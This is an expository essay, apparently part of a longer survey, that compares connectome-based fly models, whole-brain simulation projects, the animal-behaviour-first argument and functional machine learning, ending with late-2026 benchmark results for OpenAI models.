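The case for fidelity looks better in the fruit fly. FlyWire, a project to map the brain of one adult female, produced a connectome with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which took about five years to digitise. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a running model by the simplest method they could. All 127,400 neurons in their version are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When neuron $i$ fires, the effect on neuron $j$ is in proportion to

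$$w_{ij} = s_i \, n_{ij} \, W_{\text{syn}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $i$ to $j$ in the connectome, and $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the predicted neurotransmitter excites or inhibits. $W_{\text{syn}}$, the effect of a single synapse, is the same everywhere and is the model's only free parameter. The other properties of the neurons come from earlier studies of flies. The model involves no training. It also has no body, although Eon Systems, the company Shiu has since joined, later presented an embodied fly.

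The researchers make a set of sensory neurons in the model fire and see where the activity goes. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the signal reached the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. To check that this depended on the real wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths and ran the model 100 times. The main motor neuron fired in one of these runs, but it fired every time with the correct strengths.

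The accuracy of about 91 percent that news reports have often given for the model almost certainly comes from a narrow test, though the reports make it sound as if the model behaved like a fly 91 percent of the time. In the model, Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region at 50 spikes per second. They noted whether this made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, fire at all. Then they activated the same types in living flies with light and checked whether the segment lifted.

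| | Proboscis lifted in real flies | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

Ten of the model's eleven positive predictions were right, or 91 percent. This is impressive because only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis in real flies, and eleven types picked at random would probably have included one or two of them. Accuracy over the whole table is higher, at 95 percent, but less informative, since predicting "no lift" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model also missed 4 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis. All these figures concern a yes-or-no question about one movement.

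Some of the model's other predictions were more surprising. Earlier work had linked one class of taste neurons to attraction, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the researchers activated them in real flies, fewer flies reached for weak sugar water, while strong sugar water overcame the effect, as in the model. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would hardly excite a cell to which it has 78 direct synapses. A person reading the wiring diagram would probably have guessed the opposite, but recordings from flies confirmed the prediction.

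Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. This may be why the model gave the wrong answer for a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor. The model also failed on another type, Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. Asimov Press describes the model's firing rates and rhythms as reasonably close to those of real flies, but Shiu and colleagues think its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and its precise timing may be poor.

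Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined real wiring with training in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They pieced together the connections of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, and repeated the pattern across the eye to get 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. In the model, all cells of a type share their electrical properties, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million for a network without the connectome. The team found the 734 values by training the network to estimate how each part of a scene was moving in short film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

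They trained 50 such networks from different starting values and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten networks correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known from experiments. They also identified the fly's known motion-detecting neurons. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences correctly but did poorly on the direction of motion. Networks with only the average connections between cell types predicted neural activity poorly even after training.

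But wiring and task together didn't fully determine how the networks worked. One type of motion detector responds to upward movement in real flies. In some of the 50 networks it responded to downward movement instead, and in others it had no preferred direction. The networks with the correct mechanism had an average error of 5.297 on the training task, and those with the reversed one had 5.316, so a network can perform almost equally well with the wrong mechanism. Knowing how this one cell type behaves in a real fly was enough to pick out the networks in which two of its input neurons also behaved correctly. This is a strong practical argument for recording activity as well as mapping connections.

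Both fly models are better evidence for copying the wiring than for copying the cells. They use some of the crudest neuron models available and still make correct predictions about individual cells, though only for a few well-studied circuits.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram wanted to simulate a far larger brain in cellular detail. In a 2009 talk in Oxford, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The Blue Brain Project had begun in 2005 with a column of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall, containing a few tens of thousands of cells. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* sets out his case for going on to simulate the whole brain.

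His method differed from the roadmap's. He agreed with critics that nobody could measure all the brain's synapses, and proposed instead to find the rules by which a brain grows, such as which genes lead to which cell types and which cells connect to which, and use a supercomputer to build a brain from them. Whenever the model's behaviour didn't match an experiment, his team would correct the data or the rules and try again. When they gave the simulated column an electrical pulse in 2008, activity spread through its layers and oscillated as it does in a slice of living tissue, although nobody had programmed it to.

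In January 2013 the Human Brain Project, which brought together about 130 universities, won a European Union prize of up to €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014, just after the project had dropped much of its research on cognition from its core plans, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission complaining that it was too narrow and badly run. After a mediator largely sided with the critics in 2015, the project changed its leadership and Markram lost control of it. That year his group published its most detailed reconstruction, a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after spending roughly €600 million. It had not produced a simulated human brain, but it left behind brain atlases, brain-inspired computers and a shared computing platform for researchers.

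The main dispute was over whether modellers need a question before they add detail. Many of the critics thought they did. A scientist who wants to explain how a rat remembers a route can tell which details help, but one who wants to model everything has no reason to stop adding them. Markram answered that the model would reveal gaps in existing knowledge and so direct new experiments. As a final test, he proposed putting the virtual brain in a virtual body to see whether it could learn skills. But Scientific American places this test at the end of the project. Until then, his team could compare the model only with the activity of cells and tissue, and oscillations like those in a slice are weak evidence because many different networks oscillate.

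Markram was right that nobody can know beforehand which biological details matter, but he made the mistake of trying to find out in a brain where most of them could not be measured.

### Detail first, in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues apply the same principle to different animals. Their "detail-first" strategy starts with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. For each species, researchers would map the wiring and the molecules, and record the activity and the responses to stimulating individual cells, all in the same individuals. With a validated model of this kind, they could remove one ingredient at a time and see whether the predictions got worse, much as Lappalainen's team did for the fly's eye. They would pay to measure those ingredients in a mouse only after these tests. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, also want to begin with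 the worm. They hope to learn how molecules together produce a neuron's activity, and how neurons together produce behaviour.

The strategy also addresses the difficulty of recording neural activity, which grows with brain size. Technicians can take years to image a dead brain if necessary, so no physical barrier prevents them from mapping a mouse brain or even a human one. But they must record activity while the animal is alive, and light and electrodes can reach only a limited number of cells in a large brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mammalian recordings to stay incomplete for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and they can learn how to do that only in animals where they can check their answers.

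The work on small animals is also still incomplete. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain and about half of the worm's neurons, mostly with calcium imaging, which is too slow to show single spikes. Voltage imaging is fast enough, but it has recorded tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons only for short periods. Few datasets combine the wiring and activity of the same individual, and most connectomes contain little information about molecules. Most models leave out neuromodulators almost entirely.

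Researchers also have no agreed test of success. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, unlike artificial intelligence, where nobody could measure how much work remained. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the field still lacked standard criteria for judging an emulation. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity.

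Even a complete copy of a worm's or fly's nervous system might mislead researchers about the human brain. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to spike. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most of their neurons as single compartments partly because many cells in that part of the fly are so small. A human cortical neuron is far larger and has long branching dendrites, so a detail that researchers can safely leave out of a fly model may be necessary in a human one. Researchers would have to test this by moving from the fly to the mouse, but they don't have complete recordings for the mouse.

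## The case for aiming at animal-like behaviour first

A model can have as many neurons as a person, or an accurate wiring diagram, and still do nothing that an animal does. Some researchers would therefore aim first to reproduce the behaviour of animals much simpler than people. A simulation that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished in 2005 helps explain why.

Izhikevich, then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, simulated 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) synapses. The blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* copies out the account from his website. The network represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square, along with parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and clusters of neurons that moved between active and quiet states. One second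 of this activity took 50 days on 27 processors, so the slowdown was

$$\frac{50 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}}{1 \text{ second}} = 4.32 \text{ million}$$

A minute of activity would have taken more than eight years to simulate. The network also could not have learned anything, because the human-sized version left out plasticity.

In his account, Izhikevich asks why he did it. He is usually said to have answered that size matters less than what goes into the model and how it is embedded in an environment. The blogger who copied the account reacted similarly, and wanted to know how small, simple and slow a brain could be and still show intelligence.

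Izhikevich was still interested in size, though. TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity* reports a lecture in which he said that he and his colleagues might run a human-sized model in real time by 2016, on just under a million processors. This would have taken about 117 million of the processors he used in 2005, even if they shared the work perfectly, so he was counting on much faster chips. The Digital Brain run of 2024 still fell far short of real time.

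Izhikevich was also confident about his model neuron. In Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013), he said that an expert could not tell the model's response from a real neuron's if both were given the same stimulus. Even if he was right, this tests only one cell, and a network of 100 billion cells that each pass the test may still do nothing useful. By the time of the interview, he was running a company that develops software for robots.

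His colleague Gerald Edelman was already building "brain-based devices", in which a detailed simulated brain controls a mobile platform with sensors and motors, and has to learn for itself how to categorise the signals it receives (Edelman, 2007). Chris Eliasmith's group later built Spaun, which has 2.5 million neurons, one for every 40,000 in Izhikevich's network. Spaun has a simulated arm and an eye that takes in digital images, and it can recognise a digit, remember it and draw it. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith complains that the very large models do not remember, see, move or learn, which makes them hard to evaluate in terms of what a brain is for.

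Drawing digits is something people do, however, and Spaun's example does not explain why anyone should begin with animals.

### The argument from evolution

The case for beginning with animals rests on the history of life. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains evolved to control bodies.
2. Evolution worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and on language and abstract reasoning only briefly.
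3. Abilities that took evolution longer are harder to build, and the recent ones depend on the old ones.
4. Therefore a system that matched a mouse would have solved most of the problem of human-level AI.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave a well-known version of this argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He pointed out that vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, while humans in roughly their present form appeared only about 2.5 million years ago. He concluded that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and keep itself alive. He built his robots in the same order, getting each layer of control working before he added the next. The first layer kept the robot from hitting things, and the layers above it made the robot wander and then explore. He did not try to copy neurons.

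Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, had noticed that computers could play checkers like an adult but could not see or move around as well as a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people find seeing and walking easy only because evolution has had so long to perfect them. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) quotes his description of abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He believed the trick works only because much older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

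That 2023 journal paper has 27 authors, including prominent figures from both neuroscience and machine learning. They infer that most of the work of developing general AI could be matching animals' perceptual and motor abilities, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. As evidence, they point out that computers could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built a machine that could fetch the board and pieces, set them up and make its own moves by hand. Nor could any machine build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. Animals are also practical targets because neuroscientists already have large collections of data on the behaviour and brain activity of rats, mice and monkeys.

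Yann LeCun, one of the authors, has long compared AI systems with house cats and says that cats understand the physical world better. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that develops "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he described language as a thin layer on top.

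People can agree on an animal as the target and still disagree about how much biological fidelity they need to reach it. LeCun and Sutton want machines that learn about the world as animals do, and expect to get them from better learning methods. Neither thinks that engineers must copy a squirrel's or cat's neurons. Zador and colleagues put more weight on neuroscience. They want researchers to study real circuits for principles that engineers can use, and to work out which details AI can ignore.

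### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test" to make the target concrete. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The embodied version compares an artificial animal, which can be a robot or a simulated body, with a living animal of the same species. The artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's.

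The test depends on what the species can do. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers can compare the model's behaviour with much of the species' ethogram, a catalogue of everything the animal normally does. They can make this comparison quantitative by using cameras to track the animal's posture in three dimensions. Detailed models of skeletons, muscles and tendons let them run the tests in simulation before building any hardware.

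The tests get harder in roughly the order in which abilities evolved. Almost every animal moves towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as threats. More demanding skills include combining sight with smell, finding the way back to an earlier location, weighing a likely meal against a likely danger, and handling objects precisely. Zador and colleagues suggest a sequence from worms and flies through fish to rodents and primates, with each stage building on the one before. The stages overlap, though. Most of these skills exist to some extent even in worms, so passing the worm's test would require far more than making a simulated worm crawl. Higher species mainly have more elaborate versions of these skills and more ways to combine them.

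Aiming at animal-like behaviour first is an attractive way to organise research, because researchers can learn from a failed test what to work on next. If an artificial beaver builds only half a dam, the problem is obvious, whereas a simulation of the whole human cortex may offer little guidance until it does something recognisable. Competitions on shared tasks have also helped machine learning to progress, and Zador and colleagues hope that standard versions of the animal tests will do the same for this research.

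The pass mark is not entirely clear, because whether two animals are indistinguishable depends on how long one watches them and in what circumstances. A model might walk just like a mouse across a flat floor for ten seconds, then fail when a researcher puts a strange object in its way. A convincing test would have to run for a long time and include situations that the model had not met in training. Zador and colleagues care about this kind of flexibility, and they criticise game-playing systems that collapse when someone changes the rules slightly. But they also want research groups to adjust the test to their own needs, so "matching a mouse" could mean walking like one in one laboratory and remembering where the food was in another.

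The test also leaves out one of the animal abilities they admire most, which is running on very little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, whereas training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for about 5,700 years. A judge who watches only behaviour would pass a convincing artificial mouse however much energy it used. The test also cannot show that the model works as a mouse's brain does, though this may not matter to engineers who only want the abilities.

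### Brains without a niche

*Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* (Stiefel and Brooks, 2019; this is D. S. Brooks, not the roboticist) gives four reasons why attempts to simulate a whole mammalian brain had not come close to explaining even how an animal behaves. One is that the projects usually lacked a clear hypothesis to test. Another is that they had too few measurements to fix the models' parameters. This problem persists even in tiny, thoroughly studied nervous systems, such as the worm's or the cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, because the parameters vary between individuals and change over time. A third is that nervous systems have several levels of organisation, each of which needs its own methods.

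The fourth reason supports aiming at animal-like behaviour most directly. Evolution fitted each animal's brain closely to its ecological niche, the way of life by which the species survives. A bat's brain has to deal with echoes, and a beaver's with running water and wood. If so, it is hard to say what a simulated brain with no body or surroundings should be doing at any given moment. Researchers can compare its rhythms with recordings, as Izhikevich and many others did, but a brain's job is to keep an animal alive, and such a simulation cannot succeed or fail at that.

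This last inference goes further than Stiefel and Brooks do, and it is too strong for every use of a brain model. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has no body, yet it made predictions about feeding that the researchers could check in living flies. They knew from the fly's niche which neurons to stimulate and which response to look for. So a model without a body can be used to answer a narrow question, but a model meant to achieve intelligence in general has no such question to answer unless someone gives it a body and something to do.

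The body has to suit the brain as well. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* illustrates this with the cartoon villain Krang, a reptilian brain in a two-legged robot. In reality, tuning the robot so that such a brain could control it would take intense engineering or millions of years of evolution. Anyone who downloads a mouse connectome into a generic robot would face the same problem, because the brain sends commands suited to certain muscles and expects the sensations that those muscles would cause.

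But the point about niches also raises a problem for the argument from evolution. Zador and colleagues expect that once an AI system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, perhaps even to humans, may be straightforward. They reason that species evolve new sensorimotor skills quickly, so the core they share must be a good foundation. If instead each brain is a collection of solutions to the problems its own ancestors met, an artificial beaver might have many abilities specific to building dams and few that could be reused in other systems. The case for starting with animals depends on the shared core being large, and how large it is remains an empirical question.

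### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which fails if taken literally. It would make abstract thought about 0.02 percent of the work, because 100,000 years is that share of 500 million. Nobody in this debate claims anything so exact, but it is still unclear whether the time taken is even a rough guide to the amount of work.

One reason for doubt is that evolution was not directed towards reasoning. An ability may appear late because it was hard to evolve, or because few animals would have gained much from it earlier. Those hundreds of millions of years also produced immune systems, digestion and muscles as well as brains, whereas engineers can buy cameras and motors. Engineers can also take a good design from anywhere, while evolution mostly has to modify existing animals. Wheels, for example, are among the easier things for people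 to make, but no animal evolved to roll on them.

The timing can also support the opposite conclusion. Eyes evolved many times, in lineages as different as squid and mammals, which suggests that they evolve fairly easily. As far as anyone knows, full human language evolved only once, after animals had had good senses and limbs for hundreds of millions of years. Since language is useful, its rarity suggests that it may be the hard part.

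Defenders of the argument reply that the human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees only several million years ago, which left little time for complicated new machinery to evolve. So whatever makes people different must be a modest addition to what other apes have. This is plausible, but engineers who had built an artificial chimpanzee would still need to know what to add, and a small addition can be difficult to discover, just as a short password can be difficult to guess.

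Moravec's paradox is better evidence than the dates, because it concerns what engineers have found difficult. For decades they had more success getting machines to play chess and do algebra than to walk across a cluttered room. This supports the view that the abilities people take for granted involve a lot of work they don't notice. But the paradox also weakens the case for building animal abilities first, because part of the paradox is that abstract tasks are comparatively easy for computers. Language models now hold conversations, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, although nobody first built a machine with the abilities of a mouse. This should not have been possible if abstract thought required an animal's sensorimotor knowledge.

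One could answer that the models did not really skip the animal stage, because they learned from text by people who had bodies. Descriptions of dropped glasses and heavy suitcases contain some of the writers' physical knowledge, which a system can learn without physical experience of its own. In 2022 Zador and colleagues argued that such second-hand knowledge was inadequate, because language models, which had no grounding in real-world experience, still struggled with many basic aspects of causal reasoning and physical common sense. Language models have improved so much since then that this complaint needs new evidence. The older complaint about robots holds up better, though robots are improving too.

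The case for aiming at animal-like behaviour first therefore depends largely on what "human-level" includes. Animal-like control of a body looks like a large part of the problem for a system that has to cook, nurse and repair roofs, and Brooks and Moravec were right to expect it to be hard. A system that does only the cognitive work a person could do at a desk may need much less of it, and the evolutionary argument gives no good reason to think that researchers must match a mouse's abilities before they can build such a system.

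### From a mouse to a person

Even if somebody builds an artificial mouse that passes every test, the argument holds only if human-level intelligence is a short step further. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and the hopeful view is that it is mostly more of the same tissue. The cortex has a similar layered structure in both species, so evolution may have produced a general-purpose circuit and then made many more copies of it. Humans also face the mouse's basic problems of finding food, avoiding danger and remembering places. On this view, someone who understood the mouse's circuit could get most of the way to human-level intelligence by enlarging it.

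Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, which is a problem for the simple version of this argument. However, most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and an elephant's cortex has fewer than a human's, so one can still hold that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. A more serious objection is that people differ from mice in what they learn and from whom. A child spends years among adults who talk, correct mistakes and pass on knowledge that took thousands of years to accumulate. A mouse with a brain 1,200 times larger, raised among ordinary mice, would have nobody to teach it algebra. It might also lack whatever disposes children to imitate adults and learn language. A test based on mice leaves out other people, who make up much of the human niche.

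The philosopher Matteo Colombo raises a related doubt in *Why build a virtual brain?* (2016). He argues that the main obstacle to brain-like machines is that researchers have not yet found the general principles that make living brains so flexible, rather than a lack of biological realism, and that adding detail or neurons will not supply those principles. He cites Eliasmith's warning about scaling up a network: "we may not know which 'same' is most relevant until we actually scale". In the cortex, the relevant "same" might be the number of neurons in a circuit, the number of circuits, or the pattern of long-range connections between them, all of which differ between a mouse and a person.

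Zador and colleagues would agree with Colombo that principles are needed, and they see animals as the best place to look for them. This is the more defensible reason for aiming at a mouse. If researchers understood why their artificial mouse behaved flexibly, they could enlarge different parts of it, give it a richer environment and see whether it learned things that no mouse can. If they had only trained it to reproduce recordings of mice, it might pass the same tests without their knowing which parts to enlarge.

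## The case for building functions without copying the brain

To train a system to do a task, engineers need a way to score its attempts and a procedure that adjusts it when the score is poor, but they don't need to know which parts of a mouse's brain make the mouse flexible. Functional machine learning works this way, and it has produced nearly all the AI systems that people now compare with human workers.

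Supporters of this approach hold that intelligence is a matter of function. If a program reads a contract, finds two clauses that contradict each other and explains the problem, it has done legal work, whatever went on inside it. A pocket calculator has none of the brain's machinery for adding, yet nobody doubts that it adds. The Transmitter points to a precedent in the history of computing. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer cited only one paper, McCulloch and Pitts's account of nerve cells as logic devices, but computer science soon developed separately from the study of the brain.

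### Constraints that machines do not share

Evolution built brains under constraints that engineers don't face. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that evolution would therefore have favoured compact and ingenious circuits even if a much bigger, simpler network could do the same things. A long childhood is dangerous, so animals born with instincts were more likely to survive than those that had to learn everything. A brain also has to make an animal want to survive and reproduce, and much of its structure may serve that purpose rather than intelligence.

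If this is right, the brain's intricacy is poor evidence that intelligence requires intricacy, because brains would look intricate either way. The argument is a good reply to anyone who only lists features that brains have and AI lacks. Kokotajlo's critics would have to show that a missing feature is necessary and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. But the argument only removes a reason to doubt that a simple network is enough, without showing that one is.

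Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, adds that a faithful copy would inherit the brain's weaknesses. Nerves carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, working memory is small, and people cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another. His comparison of learning speeds is less convincing. He notes that a network learned to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 75.3 percent accuracy in 74.7 seconds, while people need months or years for comparable learning. The collection contains about 1.3 million labelled training photographs. A child who saw one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day would need ten months to see them all, but children can learn to recognise a dog from far fewer examples. The network learned quickly because many processors worked through large numbers of photographs at once.

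### Aircraft and birds

People who take the functional view often compare AI with flight. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote in their textbook that the Wright brothers and their contemporaries managed to fly once they stopped copying birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

Kokotajlo develops the comparison furthest. In the late 1800s, nobody could explain many things about birds, such as how buzzards soar for miles without flapping and how they keep their balance in gusts. Evolution had also needed countless generations to produce birds. A sceptic could have cited all this against powered flight, but aeroplanes arrived anyway. An assistant of Kokotajlo's collected figures on historical engines, which showed that powered flight began at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for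 their weight. Kokotajlo thinks that studying birds and experimenting with gliders determined who flew first but had little effect on the decade in which it happened. More powerful engines make the design problem easier, because even a clumsy machine will fly if its engine is strong enough. He thinks larger networks and longer training similarly make it easier to find a working AI design. He calls flight weak evidence, which is fair because it is only one example.

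The history of flight is at least as good a precedent for borrowing selectively from biology as for ignoring it. An aeroplane is a good deal more like a bird than a blimp is. The Wrights studied birds, according to the forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, and built a machine that used wings and the principle of lift but left out feathers and flapping.

Flight is also easier to specify than intelligence. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, George (2017) imagines a flight researcher who ignores birds, writes down a numerical goal for "flight" and ends up with a catapult. A catapult does well if the goal is distance through the air, but it can't steer or land. George was warning that the deep-learning successes of the time might likewise meet their numerical goals without achieving intelligence. Engineers can check this only by testing systems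 on unfamiliar tasks, because they have no theory of intelligence comparable to the aerodynamics the Wrights used.

Aeroplanes don't do everything that birds do. They can't perch on a branch, and they burn far more energy. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his view, because aeroplanes are extremely useful all the same. The comparison therefore suggests that engineers may get much of what they want from intelligence without getting all of what an animal has, which is a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw. A working machine also reveals little about the natural version. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) asks whether we should conclude that birds run on jet fuel because we know how to build jets. This is a problem for someone who wants to use a language model to explain the brain, but not for someone who wants it to do a job.

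### The bitter lesson

AI's history provides more direct evidence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that across 70 years of research, general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching vast numbers of moves. Researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess complained that people don't play that way. Go followed the same course twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from examples displaced methods that looked for edges and simple solids.

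Sutton's explanation is that a research project usually lasts a few years, during which the available computation seems fixed, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after a decade. Simple methods that search or learn improve with the extra computation, while programs full of hand-written rules are often too complicated to take advantage of it.

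"Scale" in this argument means the compute used for training and search. The human-sized brain simulations neither learned nor searched, so Sutton's lesson gives no reason to expect a bigger simulation to be more capable.

It is less clear how far Sutton's lesson counts against copying the brain. He objects to "building in how we think we think", meaning people's ideas about things like space, objects and chess positions, and wants engineers to build in only methods that can discover such things. The brain's learning rule would be such a method, if anyone knew it, so a neuroscientist could accept the whole argument and keep looking for the rule. Sutton also chose cases that general methods won, and even his account leaves something built in, since modern vision networks keep convolution, an idea taken from the visual cortex. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that language models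 are a doubtful example of his lesson because they absorb so much human knowledge from text.

### How training takes the place of biological detail

Developers of a language model choose the network's structure (usually a transformer), the data and a goal, and training determines everything else. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, with a tag for its position. In every layer, a step called attention compares pairs of tokens by multiplying their lists, and passes more information between the pairs that score highly. The Transmitter notes that attention would be awkward for neurons because it multiplies two sets of activity, whereas most operations in neural networks multiply activity by connection strengths.

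Attention has an advantage over recurrence in training. A recurrent network passes a state from one moment to the next, as a brain does, so the correction for an error has to travel back through every step. If the correction shrinks by a tenth at each step, less than 0.003 percent of it is left after 100 steps. A transformer avoids this problem by using attention to connect distant words directly.

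In the first stage of training, the model predicts each token from those before it. The developers minimise the average error

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token $w_t$ that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a 1 percent chance adds 4.6 to the sum, and one to which it gave 50 percent adds only 0.7. After backpropagation, the software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The formula does not mention arithmetic. But a model that can add will do better at continuing "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", and training therefore favours parameters that add.

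A model trained only to predict text will reproduce bad answers as readily as good ones. Developers usually go on to train it on examples of helpful replies, and then use reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that has to pass certain tests, and let it make several attempts. In a simple version, each attempt changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

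$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{attempt})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the attempt, $b$ is the average reward across all attempts at that problem, and the last term is the change that would make the attempt more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat the successful attempts and less likely to repeat the others, without anyone having to label which steps were good.

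Ishikawa describes the effect as a shift from collecting more data to using more computation, because the model produces its own practice material and can spend longer on each question. The method is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result, and harder for something like a business plan, where it is less clear what to reward.

Lappalainen's team relied on the fly's wiring and left only 734 parameters to be learned in training. Developers of language models leave billions of parameters to be learned and compensate with data and training compute.

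### Where these systems stood in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, tests the ability to cope with the unfamiliar. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's September 2026 model. These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long.

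| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing models from different companies. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9 percent to OpenAI's harness, and the contrast in the table partly supports her. With good memory, the amount of reasoning effort made almost no difference, but without good memory the score fell by more than a third. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning.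 Retaining its reasoning doesn't give a model the solution to any game. It still has to work out the rules, so the higher score is a real achievement of the model and harness together.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that a newer model had reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. That score is comparable with the 62.7 percent only if the newer model was tested with the Standard harness.

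ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a compact shorthand of its own, and used them to track the state of play and plan its moves. This is a clear example of training producing a mechanism that the model's designers did not build in, although it doesn't show whether people solve the games in a similar way.

Desk work is a different sort of test. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's figures for questions that require a model to find and combine numbers in real spreadsheets and reports. Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got more than a third wrong at least once, which would matter to an employer.

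OpenAI also rated this model "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a public model that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The category covers a model's ability to speed up AI development. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI described the High level as roughly like giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI is judging its own product, and people with such an assistant still have to decide what to research.

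### What animals still do better

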